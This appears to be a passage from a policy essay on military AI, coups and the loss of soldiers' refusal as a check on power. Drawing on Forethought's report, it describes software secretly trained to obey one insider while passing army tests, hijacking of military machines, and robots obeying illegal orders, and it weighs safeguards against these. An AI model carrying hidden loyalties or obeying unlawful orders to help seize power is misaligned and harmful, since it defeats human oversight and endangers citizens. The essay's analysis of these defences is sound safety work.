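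Players in RAND's game changed how autonomous their systems were in order to signal resolve. In a real crisis, an opponent might not notice such a change. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that it is hard in practice to tell an autonomous system from a remotely piloted one. A government could announce that its boats will now fire without approval, but it could be bluffing. RAND also expects machines to be poor at reading people's signals, especially signals meant to calm things down. For example, if a ship turns away and switches off its radar to offer a truce, software may register only that the target has moved.

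Better rules for encounters would help. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop wargame about drones and uncrewed vessels near China, run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution. The existing rules for ships and aircraft often fit these machines badly, and the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and cheated. CNAS (2024) also sees value in like-minded countries adopting such rules together, in the hope of influencing others. One country's rules can make its own machines more predictable, but they can't show whether a Chinese drone acted on an order.

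There is little direct evidence on how leaders handle doubt about whether a particular shot was ordered. The crisis games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, run in 2023 as a randomised trial, came fairly close, but they varied how much experienced national security officials and experts knew about a rival's overall use of AI, rather than about a single shot. A direct test could repeat Lin-Greenberg's design with an uncrewed boat that fires first, and vary what the players know about who authorised the shot.

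### How many people must be at risk?

The share of machines in a whole force does not reliably predict how the force affects decisions about war. An air force could be 95 percent crewed and still send only drones on the mission that starts a crisis. A garrison of 990 machines and ten soldiers still puts ten lives at risk, and in Lin-Greenberg's survey a single pilot was enough to change officers' answers.

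The risks of a hybrid force therefore depend on where it puts its people. If a drone patrols alone, its government risks only a machine, which affects both how readily it starts a clash and how easily it can end one. If the drone flies beside a crewed fighter, as the US Air Force plans for its CCAs, the government still has to consider the pilot's safety. But a missile aimed at the drone may hit the pilot instead, and neither side could then ignore the incident as they could have if only the drone had been hit.

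A government that could carry out an entire operation without soldiers would no longer face the political consequences of risking their lives. No evidence shows how much more often governments would then use force, or whether deaths on the other side would restrain them as such deaths restrained Trump.

### Soldiers who refuse

The risk to soldiers limits what a government does abroad, and soldiers can also limit what it does at home by refusing orders. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building. Some tank crews switched sides to protect him, and officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, refused to storm the building. The coup collapsed on its third day.

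A general who expects refusals like these from half his men may never give the order, so the refusals that historians can count probably account for only part of the effect of soldiers' willingness to disobey.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that automation could remove this check. In their report for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. If machines could do that work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need to persuade anyone.

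The report describes four ways in which military AI could make a coup possible:

- A head of state or general has the machines built to obey him, perhaps during a crisis when nobody wants to delay them.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains the software to obey him, and it passes the army's tests.
- A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else takes over machines that the army already has.
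- A small group uses AI to design and build its own weapons before anyone notices.

In one hypothetical scenario, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

Davidson and colleagues write about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. Today's attack drones can destroy vehicles, but they can't guard a ministry or arrest a member of parliament. The scenarios describe how a coup might happen and are not evidence of how likely one is. Nobody has yet attempted a coup with a largely automated force.

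Requiring a person to approve each attack does not solve this problem, because that person may be part of the plot. A drone that never fires without approval and always fires with it would carry out any attack a plotter in that role approved.

### How few people would a plotter need?

Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. An army might therefore become dangerous long before it is fully automated.

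Suppose a president needs the strength of 600 soldiers to seize the main buildings in his capital. Two hundred people in the army would follow him, and he can post them wherever he likes.

| Soldiers' work one person can do with machines | People needed | Are 200 loyalists enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | No |
| 3 | 200 | Just |
| 20 | 30 | Yes |
| 100 | 6 | Yes |

In this example, the protection disappears once machines do two-thirds of the work in the units he uses. If he had 500 loyalists, it would disappear once they did one-sixth of it. The figures are invented, and no real army has a known threshold. Much would depend on how other units reacted and on whether they had machines of their own.

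The president's power to choose who gets the machines matters as much as how many people get them. If his loyalists were scattered at random and every soldier controlled an equal share of the machines, the loyalists would have the same fraction of the army's strength as before automation. Automation helps him because 30 posts are much easier to fill with loyalists than 600. To preserve the check on him, a force should watch who appoints people to those posts, and spread the posts across units under different commanders.

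### Don't soldiers usually obey?

Human soldiers are an unreliable protection. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of them carried out by people. Even when an officer refuses an order, others may carry it out. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his troops took part in the killing.

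A hybrid force might in some ways be safer than a traditional one, because central control of its machines reduces the risk from rebellious officers. A colonel who plans a coup against an elected government could find that his drones won't start without a code from the capital. But the same control increases the risk from whoever holds it, such as a president who wants to stay in office illegally.

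Another objection is that the machines still need people. Flying a Reaper round the clock takes about 99 people in the earlier example, mostly mechanics and technicians, and any of them could refuse to work. Their refusal would cripple a long campaign of repression. It would do less against a coup, which may be over in three days, because a drone that is already fuelled and armed can fly without further help from mechanics. Mechanics are a stronger check if they must load the weapons on the day and know what the flight is for, since a mechanic told to prepare for an exercise has no reason to refuse.

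Commanders also remain in a hybrid force, and a president can't personally direct thousands of machines. He may not need to if software can turn a short order into instructions for each one. Commanders protect a country less if the machines will work without them.

### Building the refusal in

Davidson and colleagues want to replace some of the lost protection with rules and design. Their main proposal for the armed forces is that no single person should be able to direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. One way is to keep the normal chain of command, so that a different junior officer controls each small group of machines and a general can use them only through those officers. Another is to require several people to approve orders to a large group of machines, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

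Suppose a plotter has a one-in-five chance of winning over any one officer. If an order needs approval from three of five officers, he has about a 6 percent chance of getting it, provided the officers decide independently. A president who appointed all five might win them over together, so at least some of them should owe their jobs to somebody else.

Waiting for several people to approve a shot would be too slow for a ship with six seconds to fire at a missile. But a coup takes place in the country's own cities, where a force rarely needs to fire that fast. A navy could let one officer authorise missile defence at sea and still require three people to approve sending armed drones into the capital.

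More tentatively, the report suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. They could still be used against foreign invaders, but human soldiers would have to handle any insurrection. This rule is attractive because it keeps humans in the role where their refusal to fire matters most. A plotter could try to get around it by calling his opponents foreign agents, so one leader's word shouldn't be enough to classify people as foreign.

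Davidson and colleagues also propose that AI systems refuse illegal orders. But in a constitutional crisis, both sides may claim that the law supports them, and a system that decides for itself which orders are lawful might refuse a proper one in wartime. They acknowledge this difficulty and want many independent groups to test such systems in unusual cases before armies use them.

Other measures target hidden loyalties and hacking. Armies would buy from several suppliers whose software came from different AI developers, which would also limit shared software failures. Each weapon would have a remote off-switch that did not depend on its AI. Whoever held the switch could also disable a rival's machines during a coup, so it should not belong to the commander who gives the orders. The switch would not work on a drone that had lost its radio link, which is one reason to keep drones that can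 operate without a link away from cities at home.

The report recommends that AI companies' contracts with governments forbid such misuse. The June 2026 presidential memorandum works against this, because if a supplier can't block the forces' use of its AI, there is one fewer outsider who might refuse to help with a coup. Congress or the courts could act as that check instead.

None of these safeguards has faced a real coup attempt. A force could test them by asking a team of officers to plan a coup on paper and counting the smallest number of people who would have to cooperate. If new machines cut that number from 600 to six, the force would have lost most of the protection that soldiers provide against a coup, however many people it still employed.
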